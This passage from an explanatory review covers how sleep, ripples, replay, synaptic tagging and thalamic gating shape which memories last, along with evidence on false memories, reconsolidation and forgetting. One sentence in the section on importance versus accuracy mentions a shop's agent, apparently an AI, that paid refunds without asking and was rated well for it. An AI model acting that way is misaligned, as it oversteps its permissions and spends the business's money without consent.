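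When the researchers added a variable delay between the ripple and the stimulation, the benefit disappeared. The delayed pulses set off slow waves and spindles just as reliably, so the rats must have benefited from the timing, not the extra waves. Inserm also reports that on the day of the test, the neocortex of the successful rats became more active when they were near the object that had moved.

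These experiments show that hippocampal activity during ripples matters for memory, but they are less conclusive about replay. Replay occurs in only a small fraction of ripples (Chang and Tang, 2025, *Window to the soul*), and a pulse that interrupts a ripple also interrupts whatever else the hippocampus is doing. Replay can also occur without ripples, as Widloski and Foster (2025) found in rats performing a task in an open arena (*Replay without sharp wave ripples in a spatial memory task*). Ripples can also continue while replay weakens. *Sleep loss diminishes hippocampal reactivation and replay* reports that rats kept awake after exploring a new maze had largely normal ripples, but reactivation was virtually absent in four of seven sessions and faded faster than usual in the other three.

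Mice bred as a model of Alzheimer's disease had 50 per cent fewer ripples than healthy mice, according to *Recognition of post-learning alteration of hippocampal ripples by convolutional neural network*, yet they learned which arms of a maze held food. Their brains may have adapted to living with the deficit. *Deficit in hippocampal ripples does not preclude spatial memory formation* reports that they had more ripples than usual in the neocortex. A brain that suddenly loses its ripples for an hour after learning has no time to adapt.

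In another null result, *Disruption of awake sharp-wave ripples does not affect memorization of locations* (Deceuninck and Kloosterman, 2024) found that disrupting ripples in awake rats had no effect on their memory for places. This is compatible with ripples during sleep having a role in memory.

Even learning that fits a schema seems to depend on ripples. In *Offline generative network reconfiguration guides insight-like accelerated learning by assimilation into schema*, rats that had already mastered a set of six pairings learned new ones unusually fast, but disrupting ripples during sleep and rest interfered with this fast learning. The disruption was tested in only four rats, but the result fits the earlier evidence that fast consolidation begins in the hippocampus.

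### New and old memories take turns

Interleaved learning needs both old and new material. Hongyu Chang, Wenbo Tang and colleagues used mice to test the common assumption that new and old memories replay in random order throughout non-REM sleep (*Sleep microstructure organizes memory replay*, *Nature*, 2025).

Mice sleep with their eyes open, so Chang and Tang could film their pupils. During non-REM sleep, the pupils narrowed and widened in a cycle of about one minute. The researchers report that ripples were more likely to contain replay of a recent task when the pupils were small.

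The team then taught mice which hole in a board contained a sugary reward and let them sleep for two hours. Afterwards, the mice could not find the hole if the researchers had disrupted ripples only while the pupils were small, but they remembered it as usual if the researchers had disrupted ripples only while the pupils were large. The second group is a good control because it also lost ripples to the same kind of interference.

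In a further experiment, mice practised one location for several days and then learned another. Disrupting ripples while the pupils were small impaired memory of the new location but not of the familiar one. Groups of cells linked to the older memory were more active when the pupils were large. NIMH's *How the Brain Creates New Memories While Maintaining Old Ones* therefore suggests that the two states keep new and old memories from getting mixed up.

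This contradicts the idea that replay is a random mixture, but it may still be compatible with interleaved learning. An hour of non-REM sleep contains about sixty of these cycles, so over a night the neocortex would still receive new and old material in short alternating turns. The three-input unit learned both A and B from this kind of alternation.

The results show that new memories depend on ripples in the small-pupil state, but not that replaying new and old memories in separate states protects the old ones. A direct test would be to make both replay in the same state and check whether the mice forgot more. The recordings came from the hippocampus, so they also do not show what the neocortex does with the two kinds of replay.

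### What the rhythms predict in people

Most human studies measure people's sleep rhythms and check whether those with better-timed rhythms remember more the next day. Ng and colleagues combined 297 estimates of how a feature of the rhythms related to memory, taken from 23 such studies with an average of about 32 participants each.

| Feature | Average correlation with memory | 95 per cent credible interval |
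|---|---|---|
| When in the slow oscillation spindles tend to peak | 0.07 | 0.01 to 0.13 |
| How consistently spindles keep to that timing | 0.08 | 0.02 to 0.15 |
| Size of the spindles | 0.07 | −0.04 to 0.18 |
| Percentage of spindles that coincide with slow oscillations | −0.03 | −0.15 to 0.07 |

There is strong evidence that consistent timing goes with better memory, as the data favoured a positive relationship over a negative one by a factor of about 111. But the correlation was only 0.08, which accounts for less than 1 per cent of the variation in memory between people. It was somewhat larger, 0.12, when researchers measured the rhythms at the front of the head, and it declined with age.

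The rhythms could still do a lot within each brain even if the correlation between people is small. If nearly everyone's rhythms work well enough, differences between people will predict very little, just as small differences in heart rhythm barely predict who can climb stairs. The correlations may also be imprecise because researchers calculate memory retention in different ways. Ng and colleagues found that switching between three common formulas could, in extreme cases, reverse the result's direction. Fewer than half of the studies corrected for testing many electrodes and time points, so false positives are more likely, but the usual checks found no sign of publication bias in the results on timing.

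Researchers can test this more directly by playing a brief burst of noise to a sleeper just as the up state arrives, which makes slow waves larger. Several experiments found that people then remembered more word pairs, but Coon and colleagues list failures to replicate this, including one in an all-male group and one in people aged 49 to 63. Another team found no benefit either overnight or during naps. Sounds played without regard to the timing of the slow waves appear to have no effect on memory, and even well-timed sounds affect the waves less and less when played in succession.

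Stimulation inside the brain gives clearer results, though few people can take part. In *Augmenting hippocampal–prefrontal neuronal synchrony during sleep enhances memory consolidation in humans*, researchers stimulated the brains of sleeping patients in time with their slow waves. This made ripples coincide more often with slow waves in the neocortex, but stimulation with inconsistent timing did not. *High-frequency oscillations and sleep spindles in epilepsy* notes that the well-timed stimulation also made patients more accurate at recognising what they had learned.

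### Reminding people while they sleep

In targeted memory reactivation, researchers try to influence which memories the sleeping brain replays. People learn something while experiencing a related smell or sound, and researchers present the same cue again during sleep (Carbone and Diekelmann, 2024, *An update on recent advances in targeted memory reactivation during sleep*). For example, someone might learn where 50 pictures belong on a screen, each with its own sound, and then hear 25 of the sounds during non-REM sleep. People typically remember the cued items better than the others, according to *Effects of targeted memory reactivation during sleep at home*.

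In 2020 Xiaoqing Hu and colleagues combined 91 experiments on the technique and found an average benefit of 0.29 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the middle of a group to roughly the 61st percentile. The effect is modest, but much easier to detect than the correlations with sleep rhythms.

Better memory for cued items could come at the expense of uncued ones. *Targeted Memory Reactivation during Nonrapid Eye Movement Sleep* checked this by testing a separate group who heard no cues in their sleep. That group did about as well as the main group did on its uncued items, so the cues seem to have helped some memories without harming others. They helped only with neutral material, not negative material.

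Other attempts have failed. Baselgia, Kasten and colleagues (2024), in *No Benefit in Memory Performance after Nocturnal Memory Reactivation Coupled with Theta-tACS*, combined cues with weak electrical stimulation of the scalp and found no improvement. *Awake targeted memory reactivation doesn't work* reports that cues given while people are awake are also ineffective. The effect of cues at home depends partly on whether they disturb people's sleep.

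### Does sleep simply protect memories from interference?

A simpler explanation for why people remember better after sleep is that they learn almost nothing new while asleep, so little interferes with what they learned earlier. John Jenkins and Karl Dallenbach proposed this in 1924, after finding that people recalled more nonsense syllables after sleeping than after the same number of hours awake. Müller and Pilzecker's discovery that new learning disrupts recent memories also supports it.

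Protection from interference must account for part of the benefit, since any comparison between sleep and ordinary waking life includes it. But it cannot easily explain targeted memory reactivation, because the cued and uncued items are in the same brain on the same night. It also cannot explain why rats learn more slowly when experimenters disrupt their ripples but leave their sleep intact. Sleep may also help people notice things they had missed. *Slow-wave sleep as a key player in offline memory processing* (Keeble, Monaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes a number puzzle whose hidden rule people were more likely to spot after sleep rich in slow waves than after an equal time awake.

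A compromise between the two views is that the hippocampus consolidates memories whenever it isn't recording new ones, and that sleep is the longest such period. Chen and colleagues cite growing evidence that replay also happens during quiet waking rest. *Constricted pupil states index neural replay during wakeful rest in humans* (Dash, Claudino and colleagues, 2026) reports replay in 25 people who were learning a sequence of movements with short breaks. People whose brains replayed the sequence more often improved more across the breaks, and replay tended to occur when their pupils were small, as it did for recent memories in sleeping mice.

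Even so, rest and sleep may not be interchangeable. *Offline ensemble co-reactivation links memories across days* reports that cells from two separate experiences became active together mostly while the animals were awake, and this shared activity seems to link the memories. Cues also fail to work in waking people, which suggests that sleep provides something more than quiet.

### Sleep may also weaken synapses

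According to Giulio Tononi and Chiara Cirelli's synaptic homeostasis hypothesis, sleep mainly weakens synapses across the brain, even though replay should strengthen the ones that hold a memory. While an animal is awake, learning strengthens more synapses than it weakens. Strong synapses need energy and space, and a brain could learn little more if all its synapses were close to their maximum strength. Weakening them during sleep would restore the balance.

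Weakening synapses during sleep could help a memory stand out from its surroundings. Suppose the synapses that hold a memory have a strength of 1.5 and those around them have a strength of 1. If sleep weakens them all by 20 per cent, the strengths become 1.2 and 0.8, and the memory is still 1.5 times as strong as its surroundings. But if 0.8 is too weak to make the next cell fire, some of the background noise would disappear. If the strongest synapses are not weakened at all, the strengths become 1.5 and 0.8, and the memory is almost 1.9 times as strong as its surroundings.

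Luisa de Vivo and colleagues found evidence for this second possibility in 2017. They used three-dimensional electron microscopy to measure 6,920 synapses in areas of the mouse neocortex that handle movement and sensation. The area of contact between the two cells at each synapse was, on average, about 18 per cent smaller in mice that had slept than in mice that had been awake. The largest synapses, perhaps a fifth of the total, seemed not to shrink.

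This is good evidence that synapses shrink during sleep, but we can learn little from it about any particular memory. Larger synapses are usually stronger, but size is only an indirect measure of strength. The microscope shows each synapse at a single moment, so the researchers had to compare different mice instead of watching the same synapse before and after sleep. They did not test whether mice whose synapses shrank more also remembered better.

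The hypothesis need not conflict with active systems consolidation. Chen and colleagues describe a combined picture in which sleep weakens most synapses but strengthens those that matter for a memory. Replay could determine which synapses are strengthened. They also describe a competing framework, WISE, which gives more importance to strengthening particular synapses. To choose between these accounts, researchers would need to follow the synapses of a known engram through a period of sleep and compare them with neighbouring synapses.

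### REM sleep

Researchers know less about what REM sleep does. During REM sleep, the hippocampus produces a different rhythm, called theta, and the brain has plenty of the chemical messenger acetylcholine but little noradrenaline or serotonin. Rats also replay experiences in REM sleep at about the original speed, whereas replay in non-REM sleep is much faster.

Early experiments prevented animals from having REM sleep. Chen and colleagues describe one in which animals were learning to avoid a shock by moving to the other side of a box. Animals that lost REM sleep straight after training did not improve. But repeatedly waking an animal also causes stress, which can affect memory.

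Newer methods avoid this by changing the activity of chosen cells while the animal sleeps. The adult mouse hippocampus still produces some new neurons, and a few of those active when the mouse learns to fear something become active again during REM sleep. Silencing the adult-born neurons during REM sleep weakens the fear memory. *Transient reactivation of small ensembles of adult-born neurons during REM sleep* presents causal evidence that the reactivation itself supports the memory. This work is the REM counterpart of the ripple experiments, but so far it covers only one kind of memory in mice.

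Non-REM sleep seems to support memory for skills as well as for facts and events. An older theory assigned only facts and events to non-REM sleep, and assigned skills and emotional memories to REM sleep. However, Ng and colleagues found that the timing of spindles predicted memory for movements about as well as it predicted memory for words, and Keeble and colleagues review evidence that slow-wave sleep helps people learn motor skills.

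The idea that REM sleep has a special role in emotion has also proved hard to confirm. The "sleep to forget, sleep to remember" hypothesis holds that reactivating an upsetting memory in REM sleep preserves its content but reduces the distress attached to it. *Targeted memory reactivation during REM sleep* notes that emotional reactions weakened after sleep in some studies but did not change in others.

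## How does the brain choose what to keep, and does it check that it is true?

People forget most of what happens to them, and experiments suggest that a memory has to survive several rounds of selection to last. Some take place within hours of the experience, at single synapses and during replay in awake animals. Others continue for weeks in the connections between the thalamus and the neocortex.

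### Weak memories that borrow from strong ones

Repeated stimulation can strengthen a synapse, an effect called long-term potentiation (LTP) that researchers treat as a model of how cells store memories. According to *Synapses tagged, memories kept*, early LTP fades within minutes or hours, while late LTP can last for days or months. Late LTP requires new proteins, most of which the cell makes in its main body, far from many of its synapses. One cell in the hippocampus may have more than 10,000 synapses, and the right proteins have to reach the few that have just changed.

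In *Synaptic tagging and long term potentiation* (1997), Uwe Frey and Richard Morris proposed that stimulation leaves a temporary mark on a synapse, which they called a synaptic tag. The cell can then distribute new proteins widely, because only tagged synapses capture them. Setting a tag doesn't require new proteins, so even an event too weak to make the cell produce them can leave a tag.

They tested this on slices of hippocampus, using two electrodes to stimulate separate sets of synapses on the same cells. Weak stimulation of one set normally produced only early LTP, but it produced late LTP if the other set had already received strong stimulation. In another version, they blocked protein production before stimulating the second set. Those synapses still developed late LTP, so they must have captured proteins that the cell had already made in response to stimulation of the first set.

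Frey and Morris (1998) found in *Weak before strong* that the strong event can also come second. Chong, Ang and Sajikumar (2025) tested both orders in mouse brain slices in *Beyond boundaries*. Their weak stimulation was a single burst of 21 electrical pulses, and the strong one was three bursts of 100 pulses each.

| Order | Time between the two | Did the weakly stimulated synapses stay stronger? | Source |
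|---|---|---|---|
| Weak only | | No | Chong and colleagues |
| Weak, then strong | 5 minutes or 1 hour | Yes | Frey and Morris |
| Weak, then strong | 30 minutes | Yes | Chong and colleagues |
| Weak, then strong | 2 or 4 hours | Less so, or not at all | Frey and Morris |
| Weak, then strong | 3 hours | No | Chong and colleagues |
| Strong, then weak | 30 minutes, 3, 6 or 9 hours | Yes | Chong and colleagues |

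The tag therefore seems to last an hour or two, while the proteins may remain available for at least nine hours. The second window may also be long because strong stimulation makes neighbouring synapses easier to change, as well as supplying proteins. Chong and colleagues found that a burst of 14 pulses, which normally has no effect after half an hour, produced lasting LTP if it came after strong stimulation elsewhere, but not if it came before. A slice also lacks signals from the rest of the brain. In living animals the window is shorter, and a strong event two or three hours before weak learning no longer helps.

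The equivalent in behaviour is called behavioural tagging. Animals that receive too little training to form a lasting memory can still remember the training a day later if they also have a novel experience close enough to it in time, according to *Evidence of Maintenance Tagging in the Hippocampus*. Researchers saw something similar in schoolchildren who had learned about a story or a drawing. *Behavioral Tagging* explains that the learning and the novel experience can come in either order, as long as the tag and the proteins exist at the same time.

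The novel experience can be unrelated to the memory it preserves. Someone might remember a dull poster for years because a fire alarm went off an hour after they read it. The proteins don't indicate which event caused the cell to make them, so a memory can last because of when it formed, regardless of its content.

### Ripples that may mark an experience for replay

Ripples also occur while an animal is awake, usually when it pauses. In *Selection of experience for memory by hippocampal sharp wave ripples*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) investigated whether these waking ripples affect what the animal replays in its sleep.

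Mice alternated left and right turns in a figure-eight maze to get water while researchers recorded hundreds of cells in the hippocampus at once. The cells' combined activity changed gradually over the session, so it indicated roughly which lap a mouse was on as well as where it was. The researchers could therefore tell which group of laps each ripple replayed.

On some laps, ripples occurred while the mouse drank, and they mostly replayed the lap it had just run. The laps that mice replayed most in waking ripples were also the ones they replayed most in the sleep that followed. Yang and colleagues report a correlation of 0.86 between the two, over 16 sessions with five mice. Replay during sleep before the maze did not predict which laps would be replayed afterwards. Every lap took place in the same maze for the same kind of reward, so differences in novelty or reward are unlikely to explain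 why mice replayed some laps more than others.

It is less certain whether waking ripples cause this selection. Yang and colleagues did not alter the ripples to see whether replay in sleep changed, and they did not test whether the mice remembered some laps better than others. Some laps might have left the cells more excitable, which would make replay more likely both awake and asleep. Deceuninck and Kloosterman disrupted waking ripples in rats without harming the rats' memory for places, which also counts against a large role for these ripples. Yang and colleagues wrote in their preprint that waking replay provides a tagging mechanism, but in the published version they wrote only that it may do so.

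### A gate in the thalamus

The thalamus, where sleep spindles arise, also influences which memories last. In *Anteromedial Thalamus Gates the Selection & Stabilization of Long-Term Memories*, Toader, Regalado and colleagues (2023) trained mice to run on a ball through a virtual corridor, where cues signalled whether sugar water or an unpleasant puff of air was coming. Mice that had learned the cues sped up and licked before the sugar, and slowed down before the puff.

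The mice needed the hippocampus to learn the cues and to recall them the next day. Three weeks later, recall depended instead on the anterior cingulate cortex, a region towards the front of the neocortex. When the researchers silenced the cells that connect part of the thalamus to this region, but only during training, the mice learned normally and did well on an early test, yet remembered poorly weeks later. The same manipulation also weakened memory of a frightening chamber weeks after training. Mice with silenced cells froze for 39 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent for the others.

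In a second version of the task, one set of cues predicted a large reward and another predicted a small one. The mice learned both equally well but weeks later remembered only the large reward. When the researchers made the thalamic cells more excitable during training, the mice remembered the small reward too. On a measure of how well their behaviour distinguished the small-reward cues, these mice scored 0.74 and untreated mice 0.03. Boosting a different pathway into the same part of the neocortex gave a score of 0.02.

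Toader and colleagues also recorded individual cells to find out where the two memories began to diverge. Cells in the hippocampus responded equally to both sets of cues. Cells in the thalamus already responded more to the large-reward cues during training, but cells in the anterior cingulate cortex did so only by the test on day 34. The mice had brief retraining between tests, which might explain some of the changes in the recordings. Retraining is less likely to explain the effects on memory, because silencing and boosting the cells had the same effects when the researchers skipped the early test.

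The same laboratory, led by Priya Rajasethupathy, then studied what makes a memory last after it has passed this gate. The Transmitter's *To persist, memories surf molecular waves from thalamus to cortex* describes an experiment in which thirsty mice found water in two parts of a virtual corridor but visited one much more often. After a week of training, they licked in anticipation in both places. In the 15 to 30 days after training, they remembered only the place they had visited more often.

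*Thalamocortical transcriptional gates coordinate memory stabilization* (2025) reports that successive waves of gene activity distinguished the memories that lasted from those that faded. The researchers disabled certain regulators, proteins that control the activity of many genes. None of the three regulators in the following table was needed to form the memory.

| Regulator | Where it acts | When the memory needs it | Its likely contribution |
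|---|---|---|---|
| CAMTA1 | Thalamus | Over the first days | Keeps the new memory going |
| TCF4 | Thalamus | Over weeks | Supports the physical structure of connections |
| ASH1L | Anterior cingulate cortex | Over weeks | Changes how cells package their DNA, which affects which genes they can use |

Rockefeller University's *How the brain decides what to remember* proposes a model in which early molecular programmes start and fade quickly, while later ones start more slowly and last longer. In this model, a memory that has survived for several days can still disappear if the next programme does not take over. An older view held that a single molecular switch makes a memory permanent.

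Nobody knows yet what starts each programme or how the brain registers that a memory is important. In these experiments the researchers decided what was important by changing the size of a reward or how often the mice encountered it.

### Importance is different from accuracy

Novelty, reward and repetition all helped memories last in these experiments. Emotion can also help, though it sometimes makes memories less accurate. *Beyond neurons* describes research on how astrocytes, star-shaped cells that support neurons, help stabilise frightening memories after recall. These cells respond to noradrenaline, which the brain releases when the animal recalls the event. When researchers gave astrocytes in mice extra noradrenaline receptors, the mice treated a weak fear memory as if it were a strong one and also became afraid in unfamiliar places.

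There is less evidence that the brain chooses what to keep based on expected use. Yang and colleagues cite studies in which cues that mattered for future success influenced what ripples replayed, which suggests that expected use has some effect. But the mice in the figure-eight maze replayed some laps more than others even though no lap was obviously more useful.

In both thalamus experiments, accuracy alone was not enough to preserve a memory. The mice correctly learned that the small-reward cues predicted a reward and that the rarely visited place contained water, but they later forgot both.

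Selecting for importance could still favour true memories indirectly. A mouse that often finds water in the same place tests its expectation on every visit. But repetition and reward are poor guides to truth when they result from something other than the memory being accurate. The shop's agent often paid refunds without asking and received good ratings for it, but neither the repetition nor the ratings were evidence that its customers had agreed to automatic refunds.

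### Sleep can increase false memories

If the brain checked memories for accuracy during consolidation, sleep should preserve true memories and remove false ones. Psychologists can test this with lists of related words. People might study "nurse", "hospital" and "sick", but not "doctor", the word that connects them. Many later remember seeing "doctor", which researchers call the lure.

Mak, O'Hagan and colleagues (2023), in *A registered report testing the effect of sleep on Deese-Roediger-McDermott false memory*, gave 488 people lists of eight words each. A journal reviewed the study's plan before the data were collected, which makes it harder to adjust the analysis to suit the results. Some people tried to recall the words immediately, and others waited 12 hours, either overnight or through the day. Those who had slept recalled more words from the lists than those who had stayed awake,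 but also more lures, which are words related to a list but not on it. They produced fewer unrelated words that were not on the lists.

In a smaller experiment, *Interaction of Sleep and Emotional Content on the Production of False Memories* (McKeon, Pace-Schott and Spencer, 2012) compared neutral word lists with lists on negative themes. People falsely recalled more lures after sleep than after a day awake for both kinds of list, but sleep improved their recall of real words only for the neutral lists.

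Mak and colleagues describe the earlier results as contradictory. Conte, Malloggi and colleagues (2025), in *Sleep and False Memory Production*, suggest two reasons. Some experiments ask people to recall words unaided, while others ask which words they recognise. Some also test people straight after they study the lists, which could affect their answers the next day. List length may matter too. Longer lists produce more false memories even without sleep, as *When does sleep affect veridical and false memory consolidation?* notes, and a meta-analysis cited by Mak and colleagues suggests that sleep may increase false memories when the lists are short.

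It seems more likely that sleep strengthened the theme of each list, which would bring "doctor" to mind along with "nurse", than that the brain checked its memories against the actual lists. Such a check could explain the fall in intrusions, but it should also have removed the lures, and those became more common. Sun and colleagues' student network learned similarly, by extracting what its examples had in common, and a system that does this will sometimes fill in things that were never there.

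The experiments do not show that sleep creates these false memories. People may think of "doctor" while reading the list, and sleep may then preserve that thought along with the words. In that case, the error exists before sleep and consolidation fails to remove it. Sleep could also change how people search their memory in the morning, without changing what it contains.

### A memory of a reward that never came

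An experiment on mice tested more directly whether the sleeping brain can learn something false. De Lavilléon, Lacroix and colleagues (2015), in *Explicit memory creation during sleep demonstrates a causal role of place cells*, let mice explore an open area and identified one place cell in each mouse and the spot where it fired. Whenever that cell fired while the mouse slept, a computer stimulated a bundle of nerve fibres that produces a feeling of reward.

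Over an hour, each mouse received an average of 567 stimulations in slow-wave sleep and 11 in REM sleep. About 37 per cent of the slow-wave stimulations coincided with ripples, although ripples took up only 1.4 per cent of total sleep. The stimulation did not wake the mice. When they woke and returned to the area, they headed for the spot that matched the cell and spent four to five times as long there as before.

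The mice had explored that spot earlier without any stimulation and had received no reward there, so checking against their own experience could have exposed the mistake. The reward seems to have been essential. When the stimulation was not rewarding, mice developed no preference for the spot, and across seven mice, the preference was stronger in those for which the stimulation was more rewarding.

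The experiment shows that the sleeping brain can form an association without a matching experience, and that this can change what an animal does when it wakes. It does not show that the false association would have lasted for weeks, because the researchers tested the mice straight after the sleep session. It also does not show how often such errors arise naturally, because the stimulation replaced the signal that would normally indicate a real reward. The main result came from only five mice, and the researchers did not assign them to conditions at random or conceal the conditions from the people collecting and analysing the data.

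### Correction comes later, if at all

The experiments show that brains select memories by signs of importance. They reveal no step in consolidation that checks whether a memory is true, but they don't prove that no such step exists. Most of the experiments measured how long memories lasted, and in the thalamus experiments all the memories were accurate, so a check would have had nothing to reject. A better test would teach animals a true and a false association, matched for novelty, reward and repetition, and measure whether the false one fades faster during sleep.

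During sleep, the brain can compare a memory with other memories but not with the event itself, so a falsehood that fits a schema could still pass such a check.

Awake animals can test their memories against the world. De Lavilléon's mice preferred the spot less by their third and fourth visits, after repeatedly finding no reward there. People can also ask themselves whether they saw something, heard about it or only imagined it, which psychologists call source monitoring. They judge this from details such as the look of a word on a page or the voice that spoke it. These details often fade first, while the gist remains.

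## How are stored memories changed or forgotten?

Awake animals can correct a false or outdated memory only if stored memories can still change. An experiment on rats in 2000 suggested that recalling a stored memory makes it fragile again, so that the brain has to stabilise it a second time. Researchers call this second stabilisation reconsolidation. The finding challenged the traditional view that a memory stays fixed once consolidated.

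### Recall can make a memory fragile again

The idea had appeared once before, in 1968, when Misanin and colleagues reminded rats of something they had learned to fear and immediately passed an electric current through their brains. The rats later showed much less fear. Most researchers then forgot about the finding until *Fear memories require protein synthesis in the amygdala for reconsolidation after retrieval* (Nader, Schafe and LeDoux, 2000) reported a similar effect with a drug.

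*Molecular Mechanisms of Reconsolidation-Dependent Memory Updating* describes an experiment in which researchers taught rats that a tone meant a foot shock. A day later, they put the rats in an unfamiliar box and played the tone without the shock. Immediately afterwards, they injected anisomycin, which stops cells from making new proteins, into a part of the amygdala that fear memories depend on. They tested the rats again the next day, and varied the procedure to find out when the drug had an effect.

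| Did the rats hear the tone before the drug? | When did they receive the drug? | Memory on later tests |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, 1 day after training | Straight after the tone | Impaired |
| Yes, 14 days after training | Straight after the tone | Impaired |
| Yes | 6 hours after the tone | Intact |
| No | Without any reminder | Intact |

The last row shows that the drug did not simply damage the amygdala. Two weeks is far longer than cellular consolidation takes, so the drug was probably not interrupting the original consolidation. The six-hour limit resembles the one for new memories, which also need new proteins only for the first few hours.

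Recall does not always have this effect. The reminder apparently has to contain a surprise. *Are fear memories erasable?* cites an animal study in which the memory became changeable when the cue ended without the expected shock, but not when the cue began. In people, a reminder with a fully predictable outcome did not make a fear memory changeable. According to *GABAB receptor modulation during drug-memory reconsolidation*, a very weak reminder may also leave the memory stable, while a long series of cues without the shock may instead cause extinction, in which the animal gradually stops responding to the cue. The strength of the original memory also affects whether recall makes it changeable.

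These conditions are plausible, since a memory that has just made a correct prediction needs no revision. But they make the theory hard to refute. If a treatment after recall has no effect, a supporter can always reply that the reminder failed to reopen the memory, and experiments on people rarely include an independent way to check whether it did.

### Attempts to repeat the effect in people

Researchers cannot inject anisomycin into people's brains, so they often try to alter a recalled memory with new learning. In a 2003 experiment, Matthew Walker and colleagues taught people to tap a sequence such as 41342 on a keyboard. The next day, 16 people practised this sequence and then learned a new one. On the third day, their accuracy on the old sequence was about 57 per cent lower than the day before. People who learned the new sequence without first practising the old one showed no such loss.

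Hardwicke, Taqi and Shanks (2016), in *Postretrieval new learning does not reliably induce human memory updating via reconsolidation*, repeated the procedure in four experiments with 64 people. Accuracy fell by less than 1 per cent on average. The results favoured no effect over an impairment by a factor of 5.7, but including the original result reduced this to 2.1. In three further experiments, 48 people memorised sequences like phone numbers or passwords. Those who recalled the old sequence before learning a new one later scored 0.64, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.49 for those who did not. The difference was not statistically significant, but reconsolidation theory predicts lower scores for those who recalled the old sequence.

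Walker and his colleague Robert Stickgold replied that the new experiments covered a wider range of ages and testing times, and that some used different instructions. They also cited two supposed replications and more than 900 animal studies of reconsolidation. In *Reply to Walker and Stickgold*, Hardwicke and Shanks answered that age and testing time made no appreciable difference, and that two of their experiments had used the original instructions. In the supposed replications, people had improved slightly between the second and third days, whereas Walker's participants had got worse. Hardwicke and Shanks have the stronger argument, because Walker and Stickgold proposed their explanations after the results were known, and two of those explanations already conflict with the data.

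The other famous human result concerns fear. In 2010, Daniela Schiller and colleagues showed people two coloured squares, one of which sometimes came with a mild shock to the wrist. The next day, some people saw that square once as a reminder, waited ten minutes and then went through extinction. Their fear, measured from changes in sweating, did not return on the third day. It did return in people who had no reminder or who waited six hours between the reminder and extinction.

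Chalkia, Schroyens and colleagues (2020), in *No persistent attenuation of fear memories in humans*, repeated the critical comparison with 62 people in each group, enough for a 90 per cent chance of detecting a benefit as large as the average in earlier human studies. Fear returned in both groups, if anything slightly more in the group that had the reminder. Chalkia's team also found that the 2010 report had misdescribed how its researchers decided whose data to exclude. Schiller's team published a correction in 2018 explaining that they had judged the recordings by eye. Nine of the people they excluded met the corrected criteria for inclusion, and three of those they kept did not.

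Supporters can still cite successful experiments, but the overall results are mixed. *How Fear Memory is Updated* emphasises timing and suggests that several surprises weaken a fear memory more than a single surprise does. *Dissociable memory modulation mechanisms facilitate fear amnesia at different timescales* reports three experiments in which a reminder before extinction reduced fear, but suggests that something other than reconsolidation causes the short-term effect. *A systematic review of spontaneous recovery in human fear conditioning* found that only a minority of later studies reproduced Schiller's effect. In *Demarcating the boundary conditions of memory reconsolidation* (2022), a laboratory reports that it could not replicate its own earlier study. Trials of propranolol, a drug that blocks some effects of noradrenaline, have also had mixed results in people with post-traumatic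 stress disorder, according to *Mapping memory at scale*.

The evidence for reconsolidation is stronger in animals, but it also has gaps. *Reactivation-Dependent Amnesia for Contextual Fear Memories* (Schroyens, Sigwald and colleagues, 2020) reports signs that failed experiments on fear of places tend to go unpublished. A drug that impairs a memory also may not destroy it. *Acute but Not Permanent Effects of Propranolol on Fear Memory Expression* (Chalkia, Weermeijer and colleagues, 2019) describes animals that recovered impaired memories when they received the drug again before the test. The animals may have linked the memory to the drugged state and been able to recall it only in that state.

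It is reasonable to believe that treatment after recall can impair a rat's memory, at least under some conditions, but there is little basis for the popular claim that people rewrite a memory every time they recall it.

### How later learning interferes

Interference is the most familiar cause of forgetting. The volunteers who learned a second adjective for the syllable "dax" became worse at recalling the first. Psychologists have long disagreed about whether the new learning damages the old memory or only competes with it during recall.

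Chalkia's experiment provides good evidence of competition between memories in the group that had no reminder. By the end of extinction, these people's responses to the two squares differed by only 0.01 on the researchers' scale. The next day the difference was 0.17, although they had received no more shocks. The fear must have survived while a newer memory, that the square was now safe, suppressed it.

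Interference may sometimes erase part of the original memory. Zaki and Cai cite some studies in which extinction undid the synaptic changes that fear learning had made, and others in which it left them in place. A fear that returns overnight shows only that extinction did not erase the whole memory.

### A protein that speeds up forgetting

Forgetting can also be an active process in cells. In *Forgetting is regulated through Rac activity in Drosophila*, Shuai and colleagues (2010) studied fruit flies that had learned to avoid a smell. Such a memory normally fades within hours unless the fly consolidates it. Inhibiting Rac, a protein that helps cells rearrange their internal skeleton, made the memory last for more than a day. Increasing Rac activity in the mushroom body, a structure that flies need for this kind of memory, made it fade faster. Neither change affected how well the flies initially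 learned.

Rac also mattered for interference. If a fly learns that one smell brings a shock and then that a different smell does, the second lesson normally disrupts the first. Inhibiting Rac prevented this. The protein became active gradually while a memory faded by itself, but rapidly during the reversed training. Decay and interference therefore seem to share some mechanisms in flies.

Dopamine may help drive forgetting. *Shocking Revelations and Saccharin Sweetness in the Study of Drosophila Olfactory Memory* describes experiments in which blocking certain dopamine cells after training preserved recent memories, while stimulating them weakened the memories. The same cells signal punishment during learning, so they can help both form and remove a memory.

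The slower fading does not prove that Rac erases the memory, because the protein could instead make it harder to recall. *Rac1 Impairs Forgetting-Induced Cellular Plasticity in Mushroom Body Output Neurons* (Cervantes-Sandoval, Davis and Berry, 2020) provides better evidence for erasure. Learning to avoid a smell weakened signals to a particular cell in the fly's brain, and forgetting reversed this change.

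Mice have a similar protein, Rac1, but it does not control all their forgetting. *Time-dependent inhibition of Rac1 in the VTA enhances long-term aversive memory* cites a study in which inhibiting Rac1 in the hippocampus made mice remember an object for five days instead of one or two. Changing Rac1 activity did not affect their fear of a chamber.

### New neurons disturb old memories

The dentate gyrus of the hippocampus keeps producing neurons after birth, and this is another source of forgetting. The new neurons connect to existing cells, sometimes replacing older connections, which can disturb memories already stored in the circuit. Young animals produce far more of these neurons than adults and also forget faster.

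Akers, Martinez-Canabal and colleagues (2014), in *Hippocampal Neurogenesis Regulates Forgetting During Adulthood and Infancy*, tested whether new neurons cause forgetting. They trained adult mice to fear a chamber and then gave some of them a running wheel, since running makes the brain produce more of these neurons. Six weeks later, the runners were less afraid of the chamber than mice without a wheel. A locked wheel had no such effect. Running before the training did not impair the memory, so the exercise had not simply made the mice calmer.

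Running has many other effects on the body, so the researchers also used mice in which a drug could kill dividing cells. In these mice, running no longer raised the number of new neurons above normal and no longer caused forgetting. Drugs that increase the production of new neurons made sedentary mice forget. When the researchers reduced the number of new neurons in infant mice, they remembered the chamber better a week later.

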